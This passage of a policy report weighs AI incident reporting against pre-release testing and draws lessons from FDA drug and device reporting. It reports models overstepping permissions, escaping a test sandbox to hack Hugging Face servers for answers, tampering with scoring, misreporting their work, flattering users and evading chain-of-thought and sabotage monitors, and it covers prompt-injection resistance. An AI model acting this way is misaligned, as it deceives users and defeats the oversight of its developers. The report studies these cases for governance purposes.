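Much of the criticism has been about licensing, audits and emergency orders. The trade groups that fought SB 813 objected to its audits and its commission, not to incident reporting. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who warned that incident reports could lead to lawsuits, called the action against Fable "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", according to Just Security. Reporting duties are much less intrusive, but some of the same concerns apply.

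The most familiar objection is cost. A large developer can employ people to investigate and report incidents, while a company of ten may have to take an engineer off its product. To avoid this problem, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying frontier rules to large developers as companies, instead of to particular models or uses. Illinois similarly limits its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects start-ups, but small deployers are often the first to see signs of trouble. A short voluntary form for small companies, with the full investigation left to the developer, would preserve some of that information at little cost.

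A duty to report could also produce thousands of trivial reports, so Gailmard and colleagues would limit it to a few severe events. This works if the drafters choose the right events, but if they set the threshold too high, the agency will receive very few reports.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a useful report may have to describe how a model works or how someone defeated its safeguards. The usual reply is that a company can tell a regulator without telling the public. *Certified Safe* notes that the FAA receives confidential aircraft designs worth hundreds of millions of dollars, under rules that protect them from disclosure. SB 813 lets verifiers black out trade secrets in the documents they file, but they must explain each omission and keep the full version for five years. A reporting law could copy this approach, but it would still need an agency that can keep secrets,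 because a collection of unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to thieves.

The fear of self-incrimination is harder to answer. Under the European Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may reassure a company about the regulator, but an injured person could still use the facts in the report if a court lets them see it. Barring reports from court would encourage candour but could also deprive victims of evidence. A compromise would be to keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs and emails available, so that the company would face the same evidence whether or not it reported.

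Finally, one event may trigger several laws. A chatbot that leaks patients' records could involve privacy, medical and AI regulators, each with its own form and deadline. Supporters of reporting can accept this criticism and still keep the duty by letting one report satisfy several agencies. SB 813 already requires the state to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that the EU approved a package to simplify its AI rules in June 2026, and that a member of the US House had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. A federal law could replace the various state duties or add to them, depending on how Congress writes it.

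### Can small failures warn of a catastrophe?

None of these replies helps if the worst failures come without warning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they usually won't, because an organisation will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. On this account, dangerous systems fail early, while the stakes are low, and reports of those failures would be worth collecting.

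One reply is that a capable system might behave well in small tasks because people are watching, and cause harm only once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Researchers can examine a model's internals, and leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. That behaviour is a small warning, though it includes only the cases researchers caught.

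The argument applies less well to deliberate misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to trust a system. A group trying to make a biological weapon may fail several times without anyone noticing, so the public may hear nothing until the attack. If the group had downloaded the model's weights, even the developer's logs would contain no record of its attempts.

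An incident in July 2026 partly supports both views. During an internal security test, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. They used previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records and disclosed incidents as well. A serious but survivable failure at one company led another to look for the same problem, as should happen when companies learn from incidents.

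But the warning came from a test, and one of the two models had not yet been released, so a law that covered only harm to customers would not have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows the United States needs better rules on sharing such information. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Hugging Face, the target, had announced the attack five days before OpenAI explained it. The escape might have stayed private if it had not damaged anyone else's servers.

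People are likely to learn the most from small failures about systems that malfunction often and visibly, and the least about a single deliberate attack with a downloaded model. The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for that kind of attack, but so is the objection that attackers can use a model whose developer never applied for approval. The balance between the two views may also change as models improve. Amodei compares today's models to aeroplanes, which regulators can ground after a crash, but thinks later ones may be more like material for nuclear weapons.

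### Five disputed questions

The three views need different answers to the same five questions.

| Question | Add monitoring and reporting | Prove safety before release | Act when harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does testing miss? | Enough serious faults that even good tests cannot replace watching systems in use. | Little where the gravest dangers are concerned, or approval gives false comfort. | So much that compulsory approval would delay useful systems without making them safe. |
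| Does reporting find faults and get them fixed? | Yes, often enough to justify its cost. | Too slowly or too patchily to protect people by itself. | Yes, for those who favour reporting. Those who oppose new duties need courts, customers and existing agencies to do the job as well. |
| Can people define AI incidents and see them? | Yes, at least for a core of serious events. | This matters less than whether regulators can define "safe" and test for it. | Yes, because nobody can respond to a harm without linking it to AI. |
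| Will companies report, and will anyone act? | Yes, if the law combines a duty with protection and an agency has the money to investigate. | Perhaps not, which is why companies should have to supply evidence before they can sell. | Companies must fear lawsuits or lost customers enough to fix faults, and governments must pay for defences. |
| Are early failures survivable? | Mostly, with assessment before release to cover the exceptions. | Not reliably, and one exception could be enough. | Yes, or society can build defences in time to make them so. |

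## What testing before release catches and what it misses

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before its planned release, because of the results of its own tests. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report. But it had become worse in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The company decided to work on the safety of later models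 instead.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that was nearly ready is strong evidence that testing can work. However, the public learned of the decision from a newspaper, and OpenAI confirmed it only after the Journal had published its story (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in early September, gives the results. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Weidinger and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback, in which an incident leads to a better test.

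In August, testing had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's policy defines a critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company began releasing Astra about four weeks later but limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

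Developers sometimes release a model even after testing finds a fault. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's system card, that OpenAI's tests had found both models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports to users. A similar fault was among those that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. In both cases, OpenAI decided whether to cancel the launch or publish the result and accept it.

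### What a clean test can rule out

Ten trials would almost certainly reveal a fault that appears 48% of the time. One that appears once in 10,000 uses is much harder to find, but a popular product can still produce it thousands of times a day.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that every trial goes well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

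(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

If a system completes 3,000 test trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

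| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | up to 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | up to 1 |

The last row would require as many trials as the product gets uses in three days.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 0% does not show that its true failure rate is zero. If the score rested on 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 1,000 trials it could be as high as 0.3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

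Even very large tests can miss rare failures. For the same system card, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But even if all 54,000 tasks had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 by the rule of three, or about 5,600 failures a day at 100 million daily uses.

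The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that testers recognise every failure. Three thousand rewordings of one question about painkillers are closer to one trial than to 3,000 independent ones. If the program that grades the answers overlooks a dangerous dose, finding no failures is weak evidence that the system is safe.

Rare failures matter more when attackers can keep trying. In OpenAI's tests of hidden malicious instructions, such as a command planted in a web page for the model to read, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt against Astra had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts.

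Testers can search for the requests most likely to cause trouble, as red-teamers do, instead of sampling ordinary ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, went further and estimated the probability that each test request would produce a harmful answer. They then used the riskiest requests to predict how risky the riskiest would be among up to a thousand times as many. This reduces the number of trials needed, but testers have to know which harm to measure. Only actual use provides enough trials to reveal a rare failure that nobody has thought of, and someone still has to notice the failure when it happens.

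### How use differs from the tests

The rule of three also assumes that tests resemble use. If they don't, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate in the laboratory, but not necessarily elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that a system's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice, and calls this an "evaluation gap."

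Some tests are harder than ordinary use. OpenAI built a set of test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran them without the finished product's safety filters. It therefore warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test can show that one model is safer than another, but multiplying its error rate by the number of daily users would not predict how many people will be harmed.

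Other tests are less demanding than real use because they are short. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

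Better testing can close part of this gap. By September 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is apparent only from the conversation as a whole. A simulated conversation can run to hundreds of messages, but it cannot easily reproduce the months over which someone may grow dependent on a chatbot.

People in crisis are also rare in a random sample. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would probably include one or two of them. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so about 1.2 million of them would have had such conversations.

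Developers cannot ethically recruit suicidal people to find out whether a new chatbot makes them worse, so they write or simulate such conversations instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety card for an October update to two cheaper models, includes a mental health test with simulated users who behave adversarially. Simulation is a reasonable way to check what the chatbot says. To learn what happens to the person afterwards, someone has to observe real users or hear from their families and doctors.

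A model can also behave differently in other companies' products. According to OpenAI's announcement, the maker of Devin, a coding agent, was putting GPT-6 Astra into its product on launch day. Devin has its own instructions and tools, as the pharmacy app would, and these can change the model's behavior. OpenAI can test a few major customers' products before a launch, but not products that nobody has built yet. The companies that build those products can test them if OpenAI tells them enough about the model.

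Developers also add their own tools. On 29 September, 26 days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A mistake that wastes a minute in a chat could do more damage in an agent that keeps working while its owner is asleep. OpenAI could test dots before launching them, and it treated the change as a reason to publish new safety information. But if dots were not ready when the system card came out on 3 September, nobody could have tested them by then.

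Tests can also mislead because developers try to do well on them. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, or standard tests. On average, the benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the customers did. The companies learned what raised their scores and invested in it, so scores and customer satisfaction could diverge even though no company set out to cheat.

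Dave and colleagues then kept the test questions and their weighting secret, which narrowed the difference between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Because this was a simulation, the result is only a hypothesis about real markets. Keeping questions secret seems worthwhile, but a developer or regulator would still need data from actual customers to know whether the scores reflected their satisfaction.

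### When the product changes after release

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) describes what happened, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) gives more detail.

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For the new update, it changed how it trained the model, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. It later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from becoming too agreeable.

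OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release. Automated tests looked good, and in a small trial that gave some users the new version and others the old one, people seemed to like the new one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, yet none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. The company decided to release the update because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns.

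OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT flattered them, and they posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. In some of these, it applauded a user for stopping prescribed medication. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for four or five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

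This was very fast for a recall. OpenAI could act so quickly because ChatGPT runs on its servers and because flattery is easy for users to recognise and amusing to post online. A fault that gave a few patients bad advice about drug interactions would have attracted much less attention. OpenAI also did not say how many people had acted on the model's encouragement, and would have struggled to find out.

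A larger trial with users would probably not have caught the problem. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being flattered, so the fault improved the result. OpenAI needed a test of sycophancy and could have used one, since researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had published such tests in 2023. OpenAI promised to add one, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics were good, and to give more weight to its expert testers.

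Better testing could therefore have caught this fault, and OpenAI learned from use which test was missing. A developer can deal with changes after release by repeating its tests before each update, and OpenAI now does more of this. In October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released the month before, and the update had its own safety card. One of the tests on that card measures performance in cases that users had flagged.

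The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that repeated testing works. Its version number suggested a minor update, and its predecessor had just scored 0% on OpenAI's new test of overstepping. OpenAI still tested the new version and found that it had become worse at staying within its permissions. If the company had assumed that a small update to a safe model must be safe, it might have released the new version.

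### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and human judges scored 0.92. The models were better at recognising tests of agent tasks than tests of chat.

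Some models now say, unprompted, that they may be in a test. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model had said this in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. This suggests that the model behaved well in the tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

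The problem has grown since then. GPT-6 Astra was so aware of being tested that Transformer, an AI news publication, raised the concern that it might be pretending to behave well. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's tests found even more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, and that in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the text a model writes while working out an answer). He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he treats similar scores for a newer model as a sign that developers are losing ground.

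These measurements would miss a model that recognised a test without writing about it. OpenAI looks for cases in which a model writes about how it will be graded or monitored, and in September it revised its system card to clarify that it counts only what appears in the chain of thought. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

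A model's awareness that it is being tested does not alone prove deception. A person who knows that an inspector is watching may work just as carefully when alone. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall, and most of the worrying results about monitoring come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. But if a model can tell when it is being tested, a good score could mean that it behaves well in general or only during tests, and further tests of the same kind cannot easily distinguish the two.

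More realistic tests help. OpenAI's simulation used 54,000 internal tasks, which were much closer to the model's actual work than an invented scenario would be. Researchers can also examine a model's internals, as Anthropic did. Both methods may become less effective as models get better at detecting small differences between simulated and real work.

The most direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. If it oversteps its permissions in none of 10,000 tests but in 50 of 10,000 similar real tasks, the developer has good reason to suspect the tests. OpenAI automatically monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which could provide this comparison. However, a model that can recognise a test may also learn to recognise a monitor. When researchers asked Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors.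 Customer reports of harm, such as missing files, do not depend on what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

### Short deadlines and limited access

Testers miss some faults because they do not have enough time. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them told her that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

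METR had about three weeks to test two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, before their release. It found that o3 tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of its attempts at METR's tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. METR had connected the models only to simple tools and expected that more work would have improved their performance, so its results were a minimum estimate of what the models could do. METR concluded that testing capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

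A rushed or badly configured test can also produce a wrong score. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. Nothing suggests that the error hurt anyone, but a hospital that consulted the model's card before the correction would have seen the wrong figures.

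Better testing could close this gap more completely than the others, because developers set the deadlines and decide what outsiders can see. In the 2026 assessments inside developers' own systems, outside evaluators had much more access than METR had with o3. OpenAI's four-week delay of Astra shows that a leading developer can give its testers more time when the danger seems serious enough.

More time has diminishing returns, though. By the rule of three, testers who want to lower their upper limit on the failure rate tenfold need ten times as many trials without a failure. Computers can run many of those trials at once, but a study of how people come to depend on a chatbot over six months can't be shortened that way. During those months the developer may update the model, and customers may start using it for purposes the study did not cover.

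## What reporting on drugs and medical devices has found and missed

Most drug trials end within a few years, so they can miss harms that develop slowly. The rule of three applies to these trials as it does to tests of AI, so even a trial with thousands of patients can miss a rare reaction.

RotaShield, an American vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, had a rare but dangerous side effect. In the trials before its approval in 1998, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a blockage of the bowel, too few for researchers to rule out chance. By July 1999 doctors and others had sent 15 reports of the blockage to the national reporting system for vaccines. Health officials recommended suspending vaccination that month, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 infants. Fifteen reports were enough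 to prompt action because the blockage was rare and conspicuous, it usually appeared soon after a dose, and the trials had given doctors a reason to look for it.

### How the United States added reporting to approval

The poisonous strep medicine of 1937 led Congress to require evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. Thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for nausea, later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA had not approved it, but the disaster led Congress to tighten the drug law in 1962. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, and to tell the FDA about adverse reactions they learned of after approval.

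Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices only in 1976. The agency issued its first reporting rule for devices in September 1984, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005). The rule covered manufacturers and importers, but hospitals, where many faults are discovered, did not have to report until Congress passed another law in 1990.

### What happens to a device report

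Each deadline in the current rules runs from the day an organisation learns of the event. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists the main duties:

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need urgent action to protect the public, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
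| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if nobody knows who made the device | 10 working days |

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, starts running too fast, and a nurse stops it before it does any harm. The hospital does not have to tell anyone. If it complains to the manufacturer, the manufacturer must evaluate the complaint, and must report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. This reporting rule therefore covers some near misses, but only if the manufacturer hears about them.

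Reports on medical devices go into a public, searchable database called MAUDE. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* counts more than two million reports a year and warns that a report does not prove that the device caused the event. Drug reports go into a separate database. A drug company has 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and not listed on the drug's label, while doctors and patients report voluntarily.

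Reports can lead the FDA to warn doctors, inspect a factory, order further studies or seek a recall. A recall may mean correcting a device instead of removing it. In 2022, for example, FDA staff reviewed reports that a silicone breathing tube was not ventilating patients properly, and warned health care providers that the tube could block the airway and cause death. Two days later the manufacturer told its customers what to do if a blockage occurred. That September the FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

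*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. Manufacturers had identified the problem in 96% of them. The FDA has had the power to order a recall since 1990 but has used it only four times, most recently in 1992. Reporting may still have contributed to the voluntary recalls, because manufacturers may have learned of faults from hospitals' complaints. They may also recall devices partly because they know the FDA could force them to.

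The European Union sets shorter deadlines. Under its Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must tell national authorities about a serious incident within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal a gradual problem that no single event would. When a manufacturer corrects a device already in use, it sends customers a field safety notice, and national regulators publish these notices. The regulation does not require hospitals to report, though some member states do.

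### How few problems reached the FDA

The best-known figure on underreporting comes from GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986). The auditors asked a nationally representative sample of hospitals about their most significant problems in 1984 with ten types of device, including heart valves and infusion pumps. They then traced how far reports of each problem had passed from one organisation to the next.

Chelimsky (1987) told Congress in *Medical Devices* that hospitals had reported only 593 of an estimated 1,175 device problems to anyone outside the hospital. The auditors found 12% of the incidents in manufacturers' central files and fewer than 1% of the problems in the FDA's. Hospitals were less likely to report a problem if it had injured a patient, and one unreported problem involved a death. Hospitals made 83% of their reports orally, and many reached only a manufacturer's regional office. More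 than half of the staff surveyed did not know they could report to the FDA.

The auditors deliberately picked troublesome devices, and they accepted that the FDA does not need to hear about every problem. Their figure also dates from when reporting was voluntary, before the first reporting rule took effect in December 1984. It is therefore weak evidence of how much goes unreported today, although the FDA still lists underreporting among the limits of its data.

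Making reports compulsory did not quickly fix underreporting. GAO (1989) found that in any given year, only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1990) reports that the manufacturer of a home monitor for people who stop breathing in their sleep had 82 complaints on file, 70 of which gave a patient's death as the reason for returning the monitor. A family may return a monitor that played no part in the death, but only an investigation can establish that.

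After the 1990 law, the FDA had more reports than it could follow up. Manufacturers sent almost four times as many in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the previous four years, according to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting*, but the agency did not systematically ensure that anyone dealt with the reported problems promptly.

Some companies still don't report incidents as the rules require. In 2023 an FDA investigator learned that a manufacturer had not reported burns from its warming blankets, and the company began a recall in December 2024. ProPublica reports that Philips received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before it began a recall, and that it did not notify the FDA. An inspection exposed the first failure and journalists exposed the second, so a regulator needs a way to learn of incidents that does not depend on the company's own reports.

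### Reports that doctors could not see

By the late 1990s, about 15 FDA employees were reviewing thousands of device reports a month, many of them nearly identical. The agency therefore began letting some manufacturers send a spreadsheet every few months instead. These summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the agency's public database. Larry Kessler, the former official who proposed the arrangement, said it let reviewers look quickly for new problems or sudden rises, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

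The FDA's summary reporting programme grew to cover about 100 devices, and few people outside the agency knew of it. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when a surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database, for similar cases and found none. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while manufacturers reported nearly 10,000 to the FDA in summaries.

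In 2019, the FDA ended the hidden reporting programme and published 5.7 million of the hidden reports, after KFF Health News had revealed the programme's extent. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* says that, by the FDA's own count, 56,000 of nearly 110,000 stapler reports from 2011 to 2018 had been hidden. The FDA later moved staplers into a higher risk class. It had held much of this evidence for years, but surgeons choosing a stapler had not seen it and could not press for a change.

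Summary reporting continued after 2019. The FDA runs an open programme for some malfunctions, and a BMJ study has found that it also continued to grant exemptions it never made public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that manufacturers entered "insufficient information" as the device problem in 38% of the summaries. In 11%, they wrongly indicated that the summary covered a single event, so anyone counting reports would miss nearly 12,000 events.

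An agency that received thousands of similar complaints about one chatbot would have good reason to accept summaries too. It could avoid the worst of these faults by publishing the summaries and checking the number of events in each.

### Searching medical records for harm

In 1986 the auditors suggested that the FDA recruit a representative sample of hospitals instead of waiting for reports from all of them. The health department replied that a similar effort in 1980 had stalled because hospitals were reluctant and money was short. Electronic records later made another kind of active surveillance possible.

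The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with several large health care organisations. Each organisation has records of children's vaccinations and later illnesses, so researchers can compare how often an illness follows different vaccines.

In 2005 the FDA approved a vaccine that protects children against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox with one injection. Datalink researchers checked new records regularly and noticed more seizures than expected among one-year-olds who had received it. They compared children given the combined vaccine with others who had received the same protection in two separate injections on the same day. Seizures with fever were about twice as common in the combined-vaccine group seven to ten days after vaccination, or roughly one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. In 2008 the CDC's advisers stopped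 preferring the combined vaccine.

The extra seizures after the vaccine would have been hard to find through passive reporting. Many small children have a seizure during a fever, so a doctor who saw one case had little reason to blame the vaccine. Researchers found the increase only by comparing large groups.

Sentinel, a system that Congress called for in 2007, does similar work for drugs. Insurers and health systems keep patients' records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends them a program to run on the records, and they send back only the totals.

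Such a search can also ease concern about a product. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older alternative, also causes bleeding, but doctors had used it for decades and were less likely to report a well-known effect. When the FDA compared the two drugs using Sentinel's pilot version, new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. Statistical analysis of reports can flag a drug that appears unusually often with one reaction, but it cannot distinguish more frequent reactions from more frequent reporting.

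Both systems depend on what the records contain. An insurance claim identifies the drug a patient received but seldom the model of a device, and is even less likely to record that an AI program helped read a scan.

### What reports and recalls reveal about AI devices

By early 2026 the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI. It authorised nearly all of them through a route called 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is similar to one already on sale but usually does not require tests on patients. Monitoring after release therefore has to find some faults that a clinical trial might have caught.

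In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE for reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports linked to a set of 823 devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general.

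The categories were unreliable as well. Two reports described deaths, but neither family connected the death to the device. One injury report concerned a heart scan that had wrongly come back clear, an error the manufacturer later traced to a human analyst. The number of reports was also a poor guide to danger. Many of the 275 reports about the glucose monitor involved user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote monitoring system for hospital patients had only two reports, but both were reports of failures to send emergency alerts.

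*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* puts the number of reports on stand-alone medical software from 2015 to 2019 at 215, out of 5.1 million on all devices. So few reports could mean that the software is safe or that people do not notice its faults.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer, specialty and year of clearance. The study left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so it probably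 missed some fixes.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar but weaker result. Among 903 devices, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for other differences. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found neither a report in MAUDE nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries. They searched by product name and may have missed some, but the result suggests that faulty AI devices are often discovered by means other than adverse event reports.

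In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and afterwards received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The device's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

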